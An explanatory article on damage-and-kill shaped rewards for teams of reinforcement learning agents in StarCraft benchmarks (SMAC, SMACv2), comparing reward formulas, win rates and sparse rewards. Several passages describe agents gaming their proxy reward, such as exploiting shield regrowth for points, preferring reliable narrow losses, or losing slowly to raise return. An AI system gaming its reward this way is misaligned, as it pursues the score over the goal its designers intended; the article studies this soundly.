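# Damage-based shaped rewards in team combat games and the behaviour they teach

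## How teams of agents learn to fight from rewards

A damage-based reward is a scoring rule used to train programs that fight as a team in video games. The team earns points for the health it removes from enemy units and for the enemies it kills, usually with a bonus for winning the battle. Researchers use such rewards because an untrained team rarely wins, so a reward for winning alone gives it little to learn from. The team can earn points for damage early and often, but these points are only a stand-in for winning, which is what the designers wanted.

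*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, perhaps the most popular test bed for such teams. SMAC is built on the strategy game StarCraft II and supplies most of the examples below.

### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error in an environment, here a game. Plaat (2020) describes the basic loop in *Learning to Play*. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the rewards it receives.

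What training maximises is not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run, in this case one battle). Later rewards usually count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to 0.99 in all their experiments. At that value, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point, and one that arrives 250 steps from now counts for about 0.08. A distant victory therefore counts for little at the start of a long fight, even if the team is sure to win.

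Many algorithms estimate the value of each action in a given state, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better, so it has to explore. Agents commonly do this by taking a random action some fraction ε of the time and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. In the SMAC experiments, each unit explores independently, and ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps, so at the start every unit moves and shoots at random. Ten units acting this way will rarely beat a competent opponent, but they will sometimes hit an enemy.

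### One reward for the whole team

In SMAC, each soldier is a separate agent that chooses its own actions from what it can see, and no commander issues orders. This setting is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of the true state s of the whole battlefield, a joint action u with one action per agent, the probabilities of what happens next, a partial view of the state for each agent, and a single reward r(s, u) that all agents share.

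All units share the same reward, so the setting is fully cooperative and no unit can gain at a teammate's expense. But a unit that lands the killing shot also gets the same reward as one that wanders into a corner. Working out which agent's action earned a reward, and when, is called the credit assignment problem.

Each unit in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has a partial view of the map. It sees out to a radius of nine and can shoot out to a radius of six. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in sight, as well as the last action of each visible teammate. It cannot distinguish a teammate that is out of sight from one that is dead.

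Training happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the full game state, including the position of every unit and how soon each allied unit can fire again. During play, each unit acts only on its own history of observations and actions. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

QMIX, which had the highest overall win rate in the original SMAC experiments, uses the full state during training but lets each unit act on its own observations. Each unit has its own value estimates, computed from those observations. During training, a second network that sees the full state mixes the chosen actions' values into one estimate for the team. The mixing is restricted so that raising one unit's value can never lower the team's. If each unit picks its own best action, the picks together are therefore also the best joint action by the team's estimate, so the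 mixing network isn't needed after training. MAPPO, the other algorithm often used as a standard on SMAC, adapts a single-agent method that learns policies directly.

### A SMAC battle

SMAC keeps the fighting from StarCraft II but leaves out the resource gathering and building construction of a full game. Two small armies face each other on a map. Learned agents control one army, and the game's scripted AI controls the other at the "very difficult" setting. The scripted AI orders its units to attack at the start.

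At each step a living unit can move north, south, east or west, attack a particular enemy within range, or stop. Medivacs heal a teammate instead of attacking. In the ordinary game, an idle unit shoots back automatically when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the units their agents control, so the agents have to learn even to shoot back.

The episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out. A timeout counts as a defeat for the learning team, so a team that survives to the end by running away loses, however much damage it did. The time limit varies by map. *Shapley Machine* (2025), a paper on teamwork with unfamiliar partners, lists 70 steps for five Marines against six and 250 for three Stalkers against five Zealots.

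The benchmark has 14 such scenarios. Some pit identical armies against each other, some give the enemy extra units, and some are winnable only with a specific trick. In the scenario named corridor, for instance, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage together so the enemy can't surround them.

### Focus fire, overkill and kiting

In focus fire, several units attack one enemy until it dies, then turn to the next. Suppose five units face five enemies with 50 health each, every shot removes 10 health, and both sides fire at the same moment. If each unit shoots at a different enemy, all five enemies die on the fifth volley, having fired 25 shots. If all five units shoot at the same enemy, one enemy dies per volley, and the enemies fire only 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 shots. The units deal 50 damage per volley either way, but focus fire reduces the damage they receive because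 enemies shoot at full strength until they die.

Focusing fire takes more than one unit, and the right target for each unit depends on what its teammates are doing. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents and three enemies that are identical except that enemy A has already lost some health. The numbers are relative payoffs chosen for the illustration, not measurements.

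| | Teammate attacks A | Teammate attacks B | Teammate attacks C | Teammate holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Attack B | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attack C | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Hold fire | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the teammate is shooting at B, the agent does best to shoot at B too, even though A is the weaker target. But an agent that doesn't know what its teammate will do should attack A, which gives the best average result across the teammate's possible choices. If both agents reason this way, they attack the same target. Tao and colleagues offer this as one reason why QMIX does well on SMAC despite its restrictions, because the action that is best for each unit on average is often also best for the pair.

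Overkill happens when units focus more fire on an enemy than they need to kill it. If an enemy has 10 health left, one shot is enough to kill it, and five units fire, four of the shots do nothing. Avoiding this takes finer coordination than picking a common target, because some units must keep shooting while others switch targets, and all of them decide at the same time. A SMAC unit can see a nearby teammate's last action but not its next one.

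Kiting means alternately retreating and shooting so that a pursuing enemy deals little or no damage. In the scenario 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which must get close to strike. Zealots beat Stalkers in a straight fight. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by leading the Zealots around the map and killing them one after another, which takes at least 100 steps of kiting. If one Stalker stops to fight alone, the Zealots catch it, leaving its teammates with less firepower against all five. The Stalkers also have to keep attacking the same target, because a Zealot has a shield in addition to its health, and the shield regrows when nobody is hitting it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes teams that found ways to exploit this regrowth to collect reward. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a network with memory of earlier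 steps was crucial for learning to kite on this map, though it made no such difference on the easy map 3s5z.

Crude focus fire is not enough to win across the benchmark's 14 scenarios. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a bot that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until it dies, then against the next nearest. The bot did relatively poorly, even with the advantage of ignoring the limits on sight.

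### From SMAC to SMACv2

In 2019, five SMAC scenarios counted as "super hard", and QMIX was the only method to make meaningful progress on any of them, which it did on two. By 2023, researchers were reporting near-perfect win rates on most of SMAC, as Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) note in *SMACv2*. They also asked whether the benchmark had ever been as demanding as it looked.

Researchers trained policies that received only the current time step and the agent's own ID, with no information about allies or enemies. Such a policy can only play back a sequence of actions. On several maps, including 3s5z and bane_vs_bane, MAPPO won as often with this restricted input as it did with normal observations. On others it won less often but still won a good share of games. The approach failed completely for both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

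SMAC battles barely vary. The same units start in the same places against the same scripted opponent, so a team can win by memorising a routine. Focus fire may be hard to discover, but once a team has found a sequence of actions that works on a map, it can repeat it with little adjustment. A high win rate on SMAC is therefore weaker evidence of tactical skill than it seems.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 in response. It randomises the unit types and starting positions in each battle, sometimes placing the learning team so that it is surrounded. It also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges closer to those of the real game. The blindfolded policy failed on every SMACv2 map. Ordinary algorithms won about half their battles when the armies were equal in number and very few when the enemy had extra units.

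Scores have risen since, but unevenly. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its new algorithm had win rates of 97.8% on the SMAC map 3s5z, 83.4% on corridor and 66.5% on a SMACv2 map with five Protoss units a side (Protoss is the faction that Stalkers and Zealots belong to). QMIX got 92.4%, 48.2% and 36.8% in the same comparison. So even in the older benchmark, some maps remain hard for some algorithms. SMACv2 changed the battles much more than the reward structure, which *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as largely the same as SMAC's.

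### Win rate and return

Samvelyan and colleagues state the goal of SMAC as maximising the win rate, the share of battles won. To measure it, they pause training every 10,000 steps, turn exploration off and run 32 test battles. They plot the win rate in their published graphs, but the learning algorithm doesn't use it. The algorithm uses only the return, which by default consists of points for damage and kills plus a bonus for victory.

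A SMAC team wins by killing every enemy, so a winning team also collects the damage and kill points. But a team can collect many of those points and still lose. Under the point values that Tao and colleagues give for 3s_vs_5z, a team that kills four of the five Zealots and then dies in every game earns 64% of the maximum return, before discounting, with a win rate of zero.

Average return and win rate tend to diverge more when the battles are more varied. *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they show similar trends when a team trains on a single fixed match-up but differ more visibly on SMACv2. Tao and colleagues found that their algorithm slightly beat QMIX on average return there while winning about as often. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) gives figures for six sets of 2,000 SMACv2 battles, all fought by QMIX teams. The win rates are nearly identical,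 from 40% to 44%, but the average returns run from 11.6 to 19.12. This spread shows that return alone is a poor guide to how often a team wins. It doesn't show one team gaining return without winning more, because the sets come from different maps. The 19.12 is also odd. SMAC normally scales its rewards so that a perfect battle is worth 20, and if that scale applies here, the team averaged close to a perfect score while losing 58% of its battles. All three of the high-return sets involve Protoss units, whose regrowing shields are a plausible source of the extra points.

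Pang, Liu and colleagues had also found earlier, in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), that score and win rate did not always rise together when they used StarCraft II's built-in score as a reward in the full game, especially against weak opponents. While improving its score, the agent could miss the chance to win by attacking the enemy base.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust return or win rate when the two conflict. Tao and colleagues favour return, arguing that these algorithms are meant to maximise it. Return is a fair basis for comparing two learning algorithms, since it is the only thing either was set to maximise. But the designer chose the points as a means of getting wins, so return is a poor measure of the trained team.

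## How a damage and kill reward is computed

How much return and win rate diverge depends on the points a team gets for each event. The reward schemes all give points for damage dealt, but some also reward kills or victory, and some subtract points for the team's own losses. They also differ in how they adjust the points to make small and large battles comparable.

### Damage dealt minus damage taken

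Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, trained teams of up to 15 units in StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Their reward at each step is

r = damage dealt − damage taken

Usunier and colleagues give no extra reward for kills or victory and don't discount later rewards, so the return is the total damage dealt minus the total damage taken.

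If a battle continues until one side is dead and nobody heals, every win earns more than every loss under this formula. Suppose a team of 15 Marines with 40 health each (600 in total) fights 16 Marines (640 in total). If the team of 15 wins, it deals 640 damage and takes less than 600, so it earns more than 40. If it loses, it takes 600 and deals less than 640, so it earns less than 40. But the gap can be very small. A shot removes 6 health, so a Marine can survive with as little as 4. The team earns 44 if it wins with one such Marine left, and 36 if it loses to one such Marine. This difference of 8 gives a learning algorithm only a faint signal that winning is much better than losing.

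Usunier and colleagues were more concerned that rewards shrink as units die. A volley from five Marines removes 30 health, but a shot from the last survivor removes only 6. This would bias learning towards the large rewards at the start of the battle. They therefore divided the reward by a scale factor z(s), which can be as simple as the number of units alive in state s. The opening volley with five Marines on each side is then worth 30/10 = 3, and a shot with one on each side is worth 6/2 = 3.

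To keep the sums consistent when z changes between steps, they define the normalised return n recursively:

nₜ = (rₜ₊₁ + z(sₜ₊₁) · nₜ₊₁) / z(sₜ)

Expanding this backwards from the end of the battle gives nₜ = Rₜ / z(sₜ), where Rₜ is the ordinary return still to come. In any given state, the formula divides the value of every action by the same number, so the best action stays the same. The normalisation does change how strongly each moment of the battle affects learning.

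The damage term already discourages overkill to some extent. In one scenario, 15 Wraiths (flying units) fight 17. A Wraith has 120 health and each shot removes 20, so six shots kill it. If all 15 fire at the same target, the team earns 120 points for that volley, but it could have earned 300 by spreading the last nine shots over other enemies. One of the tested algorithms learned to focus fire in this way and won 14% of its battles. The paper's own algorithm learned to split its fire, though it still assigned more than six Wraiths to a target, and it won 49%. Wasted shots lowered the reward, but the whole team received a single number, from which the nine units that should have aimed elsewhere couldn't be identified.

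### Bonuses for kills and victory

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced COMA, an algorithm that judges a unit's action by comparing it with the other actions the unit could have taken while its teammates did the same things. They trained it in the same game with a longer formula, and gave every unit the same reward:

r = damage dealt − ½ × damage taken + 10 × kills + (200 + the team's remaining health, if it has just won)

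The kill bonus favours focus fire. In the earlier example of five units against five enemies, the damage term is 50 per volley whether the units spread their shots or concentrate them. With the kill bonus, each concentrated volley earns 60 because it kills an enemy. Spread volleys earn 50 each until the fifth, which kills all five enemies and earns all five bonuses. Both approaches earn the same total if the team survives all five volleys, but a team that focuses its fire gets bonuses earlier and keeps them even if it later loses.

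Halving the penalty for damage taken makes the reward for an even exchange positive. If both sides lose 10 health, the team earns 5 points, whereas it would earn none under the formula that Usunier and colleagues used. The team therefore has some reason to fight even when it can't expect to deal more damage than it takes.

The 200-point bonus makes a win worth much more than a loss, at least in small battles. Killing three enemy Marines with 40 health each earns only 120 points for damage and 30 for kills. Because of the remaining-health term, each point of health a winning team saves is worth 1.5 points, half a point from the damage it didn't take and one from the health it has left. A team that loses all its units gains nothing, before discounting, from saving health for a while, because it eventually loses all of it.

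### Balancing unequal armies

The armies in Shao, Zhu and Zhao (2018), in *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, are less evenly matched. In one scenario, three Goliaths with 125 health each fight six Zealots with 160 each. The Goliaths have 375 health to lose and the Zealots have 960, so a plain difference between damage dealt and damage taken would give the enemy's health far more influence on the total. Shao and colleagues correct for this with a factor ρ:

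r = (damage dealt − ρ × health lost) / 10

ρ = total enemy health / total health of the team

At the start of this battle, ρ is 960/375 = 2.56, so losing all three Goliaths subtracts 960 points before the division by 10, as many as the team can gain by killing all six Zealots. Dividing by 10 brings the numbers into a range that suits the neural network. Shao and colleagues warn that without proper normalisation the network has difficulty converging on a policy and the units need many more battles to learn anything useful.

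The reward also includes two penalties. It falls by 10 when a unit is destroyed, which is as much as 100 points of damage after the division. It falls by 0.5 when a unit moves in a direction where there are no friends or enemies, to encourage the units to stay together and fight.

Shao and colleagues' formula has no bonus for winning, but one would have had little effect because they use a discount factor of 0.9, much lower than SMAC's 0.99. At 0.9, a bonus of 200 that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.005 points, and the trained Goliaths needed almost 300 steps to win. The team had to learn from damage and losses along the way. It won no test battles during the first 1,400 training episodes, but won all of them after 3,000.

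### Fixing the share that winning is worth

Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, trained armies of 50 to 95 units. A fixed bonus of 200 would be nearly invisible at this size. Eighty enemy Marines are worth 3,200 points in damage and 800 in kills under COMA's formula, so the bonus would be a small addition to what the team could already earn. Their formula measures damage and kills as fractions of the enemy army:

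r = (damage dealt / H) + 4 × (kills / N) + 8 (if the team has just won)

H is the total health of the enemy army at the start of the battle and N is the number of enemies. In one battle, a team can earn at most 1 point for damage, 4 for kills and 8 for winning, or 13 in total. Farquhar and colleagues say they wanted to give some reward for damage and kills, but never as much for damage as for winning. With these weights, a team that fails to kill every enemy earns less than 5 points, while a winning team earns 13, whether there are three enemies or eighty.

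*Growing Action Spaces* also gives kills much more weight than COMA does. Its formula makes a kill worth four times as much as the damage, whereas in COMA's a Marine is worth 40 points in damage and 10 for the kill. The formula in *Growing Action Spaces* subtracts nothing for the team's own losses and counts draws and timeouts as defeats.

Even this reward can be delayed at first. The enemy holds its position until a unit comes within range, so the learning team earns nothing until it finds the enemy.

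### SMAC's default reward

Samvelyan and colleagues leave the exact values of SMAC's default reward to settings in the software and encourage researchers to keep the defaults so that results are comparable. Later papers give the numbers. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight copy of SMAC, describes the default like this:

r = 20 × (health and shields removed + 10 × kills + 200 if the team has just won) / M

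M = total enemy health and shields + 10 × number of enemies + 200

M is the most a team can earn before scaling, so a perfect battle earns 20 points on every map, although the total can exceed 20 if enemies regain health or shields. The size of the rewards affects how much each update changes a neural network, so this common scale lets researchers use the same learning settings on every map.

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same bonuses of 10 and 200 and a maximum of around 20. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives these bonuses, but its equation counts only the enemy's health and leaves out shields, which make up a third of what the team has to remove from a Zealot. Taken literally, the equation would also add the kill bonus at every step after an enemy dies, although the bonus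 is meant to be given once per kill.

By default, the reward does not penalise the team for its own losses. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in teams, explains two settings that researchers can use to change this. One switches on penalties for the health and units that the team loses. The other sets the value of the team's own units relative to the enemy's. At 1 they are equally valuable, at 0.5 the team's units are worth half as much, and at 0 they are worth nothing. When the penalties are off, the code takes the absolute value of the points for damage and kills so that the reward is never negative.

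Some SMAC users train with different values. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes a SMAC reward equal to the health the team removes from enemies minus the health it loses, plus 20 per kill and 200 for a win. Returns reported in two papers can therefore measure different things, even on the same map. SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC in the JAX library, has no kill bonus by default, and its reward is normalised damage plus a terminal bonus.

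### Why the win bonus shrinks on large maps

SMAC's scaling gives every map the same maximum return, but the share of it that comes from winning varies. The scaling shrinks the win bonus of 200 by the same factor as the damage and kill rewards, so the bonus is smaller relative to those rewards on maps where the enemy has more units or more health.

The table's values come from the default formula, with 45 health for a Marine, 35 for a Zergling, and 150 for a Zealot (including its shield). The last column assumes that the team kills every enemy except one, does no damage to that one and then loses. Neither column accounts for discounting or regrowth.

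| Enemy army | Maximum before scaling | Win bonus as share of maximum | Return of a team that kills all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 365 | 55% | 30% of maximum |
| 6 Marines (5m_vs_6m) | 530 | 38% | 52% |
| 5 Zealots (3s_vs_5z) | 1,000 | 20% | 64% |
| 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 1,280 | 16% | 81% |
| 30 Marines (27m_vs_30m) | 1,850 | 11% | 86% |
| 64 Zerglings (2c_vs_64zg) | 3,080 | 6% | 92% |

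On the largest of these maps, a team that never wins can earn 92% of the return of a team that always wins. An average return of 18 out of 20 could therefore come from a team that wins nearly all its battles on one map or from a team that wins none on another. Under the formula in *Growing Action Spaces*, the defeat that earns 92% here would earn 38% of the maximum.

### Three Marines a side

The formulas are easiest to compare on a single battle. Suppose three Marines fight three Marines, and each has 45 health, as in StarCraft II. Consider two close results:

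- In the narrow loss, the team kills two enemies, leaves the third with 5 health, and loses all its own Marines. It deals 130 damage and takes 135.
- In the narrow win, the team kills all three enemies and has one Marine left with 20 health. It deals 135 damage and takes 115.

Under COMA's formula, the loss earns 130 − 67.5 + 20 = 82.5 points, and the win earns 135 − 57.5 + 30 + 220 = 327.5. Under the formula in *Growing Action Spaces*, the loss earns 130/135 for damage and 4 × 2/3 for kills, or 3.63 in total, and the win earns the full 13. Under SMAC's default, the loss earns 150 of a possible 365 points, which becomes 8.2 after scaling, and the win earns 20.

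| Formula | Narrow loss | Narrow win | Loss as share of win |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 82.5 | 327.5 | 25% |
| *Growing Action Spaces* | 3.63 | 13 | 28% |
| SMAC default | 8.2 | 20 | 41% |

Points from lost battles make these rewards useful early in training. A team that improves from killing nobody to killing two Marines still loses every battle, but its return under SMAC's default rises from 0 to 8.2, so the algorithm can learn from the improvement. Winning also produces a clear jump in reward. Removing the last 5 health from the third Marine is worth 11.8 points, nearly 11 of them from the win bonus.

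The drawback is that a reliable narrow loss can be worth more than a risky attempt to win. Suppose the team can either fight in a familiar way that always ends in the narrow loss, or try a new manoeuvre that either leads to the narrow win or gets the whole team killed without doing any damage. If the manoeuvre works 30% of the time, its average return under SMAC's default is 0.3 × 20 = 6, less than the 8.2 for the narrow loss. An algorithm that maximises return will therefore choose the approach that never wins. The manoeuvre is the better choice only if it works more than 41% of the time. Under a reward for winning alone, it would be better at any success rate above zero.

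For SMAC and *Growing Action Spaces*, this break-even rate equals the ratio in the table, because a rout scores nothing. In COMA, a rout loses the team 67.5 points, so the manoeuvre must work about 38% of the time to break even, rather than 25%. Comparing the ratios therefore makes COMA look more different from SMAC's default than it is. Most of the gap comes from subtracting the same 67.5 points from every defeat, which doesn't help the team tell a good defeat from a bad one.

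In DI-engine's version, the narrow loss earns 35 points and the narrow win 280, so the loss is worth only 12.5% of the win. But a rout scores −135, and the break-even rate is again about 41%.

Ratios don't work for the formulas without a win bonus. Under the plain difference that Usunier and colleagues used, before normalisation, the loss earns −5 and the win earns 20. Under the formula of Shao and colleagues, leaving out the penalty for moving, the three Marines together earn −30.5 for the loss and −18 for the win. The win still scores higher, but the penalty for two dead Marines is larger than the reward for the damage. If moving carried no penalty, a team that avoided the battle would earn 0, which is more than a team that narrowly won it would earn.

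These figures ignore discounting, which raises the value of a loss relative to a win because the win bonus comes last. If both battles last 50 steps and damage and kills occur at an even pace, SMAC's discount factor of 0.99 raises the value of the narrow loss at the start of the battle from 41% to about 47% of the narrow win's value.

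## Damage rewards compared with win-or-lose rewards

A team rewarded only for winning gains nothing from reliably losing by a narrow margin, because its return depends only on the outcome the designers care about. Most SMAC teams still train on damage rewards, because a win-only reward gives an untrained team no way to tell a hopeless defeat from a close one.

### Why wins alone teach an untrained team so little

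In the battle of three Marines against three, a Marine with every enemy in range can choose from eight actions, three of which are attacks. If each Marine picks at random, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − (5/8)³, or 76%. A damage reward therefore gives the team feedback on most steps.

A well-coordinated kill is far rarer. Suppose every shot removes 6 of a Marine's 45 health, so three Marines shooting together kill an enemy with their third volley. The chance that all three pick the same enemy on a given step is 3 × (1/8)³, or about 0.6%. The chance that they do this and then pick that enemy again on each of the next two steps is 3 × (1/8)⁹, or about 1 in 45 million. A random team can also win without this coordination, because scattered shots add up. But on average, five out of eight of its Marines' actions are not shots, while the scripted enemy attacks throughout.

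Suppose a team playing at random wins one battle in 10,000. If a battle lasts 50 steps, two million training steps contain 40,000 battles, and the team would win about four of them if it played at random throughout. In the original SMAC experiments, however, the share of random actions fell to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, or 1,000 battles. Even if the team played all 1,000 at random, its chance of winning at least one would be about 10%. After that, it mostly repeats the actions with the highest estimated value, and without a win those estimates contain no information about how to win.

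Algorithms that learn a policy directly, such as MAPPO, have the same problem. They make an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. If every battle returns zero, the predicted return soon approaches zero, and no action looks better or worse than another.

The first win is of limited help because a single number at the end has to account for every action in the battle, and three Marines can take up to 150 individual actions in 50 steps. Many algorithms also learn the value of each step from their own estimate for the next one, so a win affects the estimates for earlier steps only gradually, starting from the end of the battle. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, point out that errors accumulate in this process, especially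 in longer tasks. Damage points avoid much of this problem because they arrive soon after the shot that earned them.

Learning from win-or-lose rewards is difficult more because wins are rare than because the reward comes late. In a set of small grid mazes, Osman and colleagues found that a single agent eventually did as well with a reward only for reaching the goal as it did with small added penalties for wasted steps and collisions. An agent wandering in a small maze will sometimes reach the exit by chance. Battle outcomes are informative too once a team wins regularly. An outcome carries one bit of information if the team wins half its battles, but only about 0.0015 of a bit if it wins one in 10,000.

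### QMIX with and without damage points

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, trained QMIX on the same four SMAC maps under two reward settings, the default and SMAC's built-in sparse one, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. Each combination of map and reward had three training runs of about two million steps.

| Map | Win rate with default reward | Win rate with win-or-lose reward |
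|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 94.8% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 69.8% | 0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6.3% | 0% |
| corridor | 0% | 0% |

The most striking result is for 8m_vs_9m, in which eight Marines fight nine. With damage points, QMIX first reached an 80% win rate after about 490,000 steps on average. Without them, it trained for four times as long and won none of its 300 final test battles, which suggests a true win rate below about 1%.

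Switching from damage rewards to win-or-lose rewards also changes their size, from about 20 points for a perfect battle to at most 1 for a win. The smaller reward could have slowed learning in a run with a few wins. It can't explain much in a run with none, because multiplying the reward wouldn't have given one defeat a higher reward than another.

QMIX failed on the corridor map with both the damage reward and the win-or-lose reward, so those results don't show which is better. Blocking the map's narrow passage earns no damage points by itself, and the Zealots can earn points for killing Zerglings without ever finding the winning formation.

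On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, damage points seem to have made winning possible but unreliable. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues reduced the units' sight radius from nine to five and kept the default reward. QMIX averaged a 31% win rate across three runs, with a standard deviation of 53.69 percentage points. One run at 93% and two at zero would give exactly those figures. On a hard map, a team with damage points may still need luck to find a winning approach.

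Two million steps is a modest amount of training, so QMIX might have learned from wins alone if it had trained for longer. OpenAI made a similar comparison in Dota 2.

### Fifty million steps with a reward for winning

More training did not solve the problem for two other algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO. IPPO is a simpler relative of MAPPO in which each unit's value estimates use only its own observations. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested both by training teams for 50 million steps in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. A team earned 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

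IPPO had a win rate of zero on all five standard maps, including 3m, where three Marines fight three Marines. MAPPO averaged 36% on 3m and zero on the other four. Its standard deviation on 3m was 49 percentage points across five runs, which is what two runs at 90% and three at zero would give. If that is what happened, the runs that came across early wins learned the map and the others never started learning. Nimonkar and colleagues also watched the IPPO teams at different stages of training and found that the teams' behaviour barely changed and remained essentially random.

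Adding more randomness didn't help either. On 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, Nimonkar and colleagues tried adding noise to MAPPO's actions, adding noise to its network's parameters, and rewarding it for keeping its choices varied. They tried several strengths of each and saw no wins. This fits the calculation for three Marines, because noise makes each unit vary its actions, but a win needs several units to make many choices that fit together.

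These tests included no team trained on damage points, so they can't show how much the sparse reward hurt performance. For a rough comparison, Osman and colleagues trained IPPO in SMAX with damage points for 80 million steps, and across six scenarios it performed about as well as a method with a normalised score of 0.956 out of 1. IPPO had won nothing in three of those scenarios in the earlier tests. The networks and learning settings also differed, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. Nimonkar and colleagues used networks without memory and took their IPPO and MAPPO settings from the library that contains SMAX, where the settings had presumably been tuned for the default damage reward.

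MAPPO did better with the same sparse reward on SMACv2's randomised battles. With five units a side, it had a higher final win rate than Nimonkar and colleagues' method, but it did worse with ten. IPPO's result is less clear, because the paper describes its win rate as non-trivial in one place and effectively zero in another.

This is surprising, because SMACv2 is supposed to be the harder benchmark. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness of the battles leads agents to explore more widely. A simpler explanation, which they didn't test, is possibly that random armies and starting positions sometimes give the learning team a large advantage, so even a clumsy team can win some battles and learn from them. On a fixed map, the team faces the same difficult battle every time. Accidental wins may therefore be more common in SMACv2, even though it is harder to master, and they matter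 most when the team is rewarded only for winning.

### What researchers mean by "sparse"

Results under sparse rewards are hard to compare because researchers use "sparse" for different rewards. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Incorporating Generalized Human*, present LIGHT, a method that gives each unit extra reward for following simple rules. One rule for the 3m map is that a Marine with less than 15 health, or with nothing to attack, should usually move. For their sparse version of SMAC, they removed the points for damage, kept 200 points for a win and 10 for each kill, and subtracted 5 for each unit the team lost.

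A team that never wins can still learn a lot from this reward. The table applies it to three outcomes from the earlier example of three Marines a side: a narrow loss (two kills, no survivors), a narrow win (three kills, one survivor) and a rout (no damage dealt, no survivors). The figures are undiscounted.

| Reward | Rout | Narrow loss | Narrow win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC's sparse setting, used by Zhang and colleagues | −1 | −1 | 1 |
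| Sparse reward of Nimonkar and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparse reward of Wu and colleagues | −15 | 5 | 220 |
| SMAC's default reward | 0 | 8.2 | 20 |

Improving from a rout to a narrow loss doesn't change a team's return under the first two rewards, but it adds 20 points under Wu and colleagues' reward. A method that learns from that reward has therefore solved an easier exploration problem than the one that QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO failed on, and its win rates don't belong in the same ranking as theirs.

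Their reward keeps much of the advantage of a win-or-lose reward, because the narrow loss earns only about 2% as much as the narrow win. The risky manoeuvre from the earlier example therefore earns more on average than the reliable narrow loss if it works more than 8.5% of the time. Under SMAC's default reward, it would have to work more than 41% of the time.

The choice of definition affects results. MASER and LAGMA were designed for sparse rewards, but according to Nimonkar and colleagues, the original tests of both included bonuses for individual enemies and penalties for the team's own losses. When Nimonkar and colleagues tested the two methods on 2s3z with a reward only for winning, MASER won 1% of its battles and LAGMA won none.

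Even the two rewards that depend only on the outcome, which give either 0 or −1 for a defeat, aren't quite equivalent. Without discounting, the same policy is best under both. But with SMAC's discount factor of 0.99, a −1 received after 50 steps lowers the return at the start of the battle by about 0.61, and one received after 250 steps lowers it by only about 0.08. A team that can't win can therefore raise its return by losing more slowly if a defeat gives −1, but not if it gives 0. So removing the damage points doesn't guarantee that the team learns only to win, and researchers have found an exploit under a reward without shaping.

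### Rewarding damage, kills or only the outcome

Rewards usually combine points for damage and kills, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Osman and colleagues separated them by training IPPO with three rewards in a SMACv2 scenario with ten units a side. All three gave the same bonus at the end of the battle. One also gave points for damage, another also gave points for kills, and the third gave only the bonus.

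In the kill version, each kill was worth the win bonus divided by the number of enemies, so killing all of them was worth as much as winning. In SMAX's default damage version, damage also makes up half of a winning team's return. The two versions therefore offer about the same total reward for fighting, but the damage version starts giving it at the first hit, whereas the kill version gives nothing until enough shots have hit the same enemy to kill it. The kill version encourages focus fire more directly but gives an untrained team much less to learn from.

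Osman and colleagues describe the damage reward in one place as damage dealt minus damage received, and in another as damage dealt alone. Only the first version would directly reward a team for protecting its own units.

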